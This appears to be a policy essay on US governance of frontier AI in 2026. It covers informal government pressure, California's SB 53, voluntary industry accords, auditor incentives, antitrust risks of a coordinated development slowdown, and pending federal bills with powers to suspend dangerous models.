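Outsiders to a deal have much less chance in court than the companies that signed it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that public clinics could not sue drug makers for breaking pricing agreements with the federal government, although the agreements existed to give such clinics lower prices. The agreements repeated the terms of a statute that gave the clinics no right to sue, and the Court would not let them sue under contract law instead.

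Informal pressure is harder still to challenge. Lawyers call it "jawboning", and Derek Bambauer's *Against Jawboning* (2015) criticises officials who press internet companies to do what the officials have no clear power to order. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to pursue a claim that New York's insurance regulator had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views. But the association lost its claim for damages in 2025 because an appeals court found that the law had not been clear enough when the regulator acted. In another 2024 case, the Supreme Court ruled that social media users could not pursue a claim that the Biden administration had pushed platforms to delete their posts, because they had not shown that particular deletions resulted from the government's pressure rather than the platforms' own policies.

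Someone who suspects that officials delayed a model to help a competitor would face the same problem of proof. Judges can review the newer tools, but they mostly do so when a company subject to them objects. The public, whose interests Nelson had in mind, can rarely sue.

SB 53 only partly fixes this. Californians harmed by an untested model cannot sue under it, and companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. The state's public records law does not cover incident reports. The Act does give at least one group outside the bargain a right of its own, since employees can sue if a developer punishes them for warning about serious dangers.

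### The case for flexibility

Scott Kupor, a co-chair of Trump's AI task force, thinks fixed legislation could become obsolete almost immediately. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules with unintended consequences.

Europe's experience gives him some support. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the EU then "scrambled" to add rules for generative models, which did not take effect until August 2025. Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can produce equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models that legislators meant to cover.

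But a legislature can set a duty in statute and let officials update the details. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The summary of the July version mentions no power to lower them, which officials would need if training became more efficient.

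In *Agency Threats* (2011), the legal scholar Tim Wu defended warning letters, speeches and private meetings as useful informal ways to govern a fast-changing industry when officials do not yet know enough to write a good rule. That fairly described the government's position when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. It was less true by October, when officials had tested leading models from three companies and had a finished procedure that they chose not to publish.

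Boeing's settlements support Kupor's other argument, that securities law gives force to audits reported to company boards. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. Shareholders separately sued the directors for failing to monitor safety and settled for $237.5 million.

But the case shows the limits of relying on investors. The first settlement was meant for shareholders who had lost money, and the directors' insurers paid the second to Boeing itself. Both came after the crashes, and neither gave anything to passengers' families, who had to use other laws. Regulators could ground the aircraft, and in the United States they did so for twenty months.

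### What the replies to Kupor add

Companies have long argued that the science of testing is too young for legislation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) quote OpenAI calling risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei giving the same reason in 2024 not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that such testing can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They do not say the tests are useless or the companies insincere. Still, the argument for waiting suits the developers, and after three years it deserves some suspicion, especially if they also decide when the science is mature.

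Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a wide coalition, including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, told Senate leaders in a letter on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord that six companies signed two weeks later does not cover Amazon or Microsoft, and it would not cover a laboratory founded next year.

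The accord also depends on auditors whom the developers hire. Bullock expects Illinois's new audit law to cause a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to give their clients the least trouble. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to make detailed rules for auditors, and Bullock, who does not blame the law's drafting, doubts that the state could run such a complex scheme anyway. The accord provides even less oversight of auditors, and Kupor's argument about boards depends on the quality of the reports those boards receive.

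Governing company by company also risks unequal treatment, as the controls imposed only on Anthropic showed, and it encourages companies to seek favours. Companies lobby over a general rule once, usually in front of rivals and critics. If officials decide on each release separately, a company has a reason to please them before every launch, and executives who already meet the president have an advantage over a start-up that cannot get a meeting. This can happen without corruption if officials simply find it easier to trust people they know.

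### The lawsuit over slowing down

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly called for slower AI development. AI stocks fell worldwide on 14 September (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Four days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that these calls amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

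American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that these lawsuits need facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors, so the subscribers will probably struggle if they have only speeches to rely on. Companies are also generally free to lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt competition.

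A real agreement to delay new models would be far riskier, however good the motive. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court refused to consider safety as a justification. Encouragement from officials might not help either. In a 1940 case, oil companies said the government had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Court answered that they would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" it, because Congress had set out another way to get approval.

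If Trump's task force persuaded the leading developers to agree on a joint pause, the president's approval alone might not protect them from antitrust liability. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

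The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved through a set procedure. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. Senator Schiff's office (2026) announced a bipartisan bill in July that would let AI developers share information about security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour, but it apparently would not help them agree to slow down. A statute that required each developer to pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with their rivals.

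### What the federal bills would add

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, called the Great American AI Act, has 45 sections on subjects from schools to cybersecurity. It would give the government's testing centre $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed it as written, mainly because it would override too many state laws. He also noted that the draft doesn't make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate.

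The draft would also cover only developers with revenue above $50 million, while the state laws apply some duties to any developer past the computing threshold, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could therefore be exempt from the draft's requirements.

The narrower FRONTIER Act followed in July. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and to pay for a yearly audit. An official would write the detailed rules through notice and comment. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation per day.

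Its emergency power is the best comparison to the letter to Anthropic. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and could take effect without warning in an emergency, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of each order.

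So the government could have acted as fast as it did in June, and a provisional order could have covered its eighteen-day restriction on Anthropic. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to state his reasons and connect the reported jailbreak to a disaster on that scale, which might have been difficult if the weakness was as minor as Anthropic believed. Representative Trahan's office says the section would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. They could probably still use export law on other grounds, such as keeping a model from foreign spies.

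Another House bill from July, sponsored by Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In the Senate, Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on an AI safety bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Sources told Gold that it was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Their talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), the day the companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump.

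On 10 June, two days before it received the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. Quartz (2026) reported that the duties would start at 10²⁵ operations for companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that any override of state law should be "surgical".

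On 16 October, Politico published a more cautious bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web. They also objected that it would override state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its own products hard to block, and the need for a judge's approval would have given it far more protection than export law did in June.

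The bills had become stricter by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary reviews have moved far from light-touch oversight.

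The SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies' own staff could use them. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, giving victims a legal claim that no agreement between Washington and a developer has offered. It would also let the testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve. Rival companies could not safely arrange such a slowdown among themselves.

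Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace of AI. But the commerce secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt a model. During those 18 months, developers could therefore face emergency orders without the testing standards that might make such orders unnecessary.
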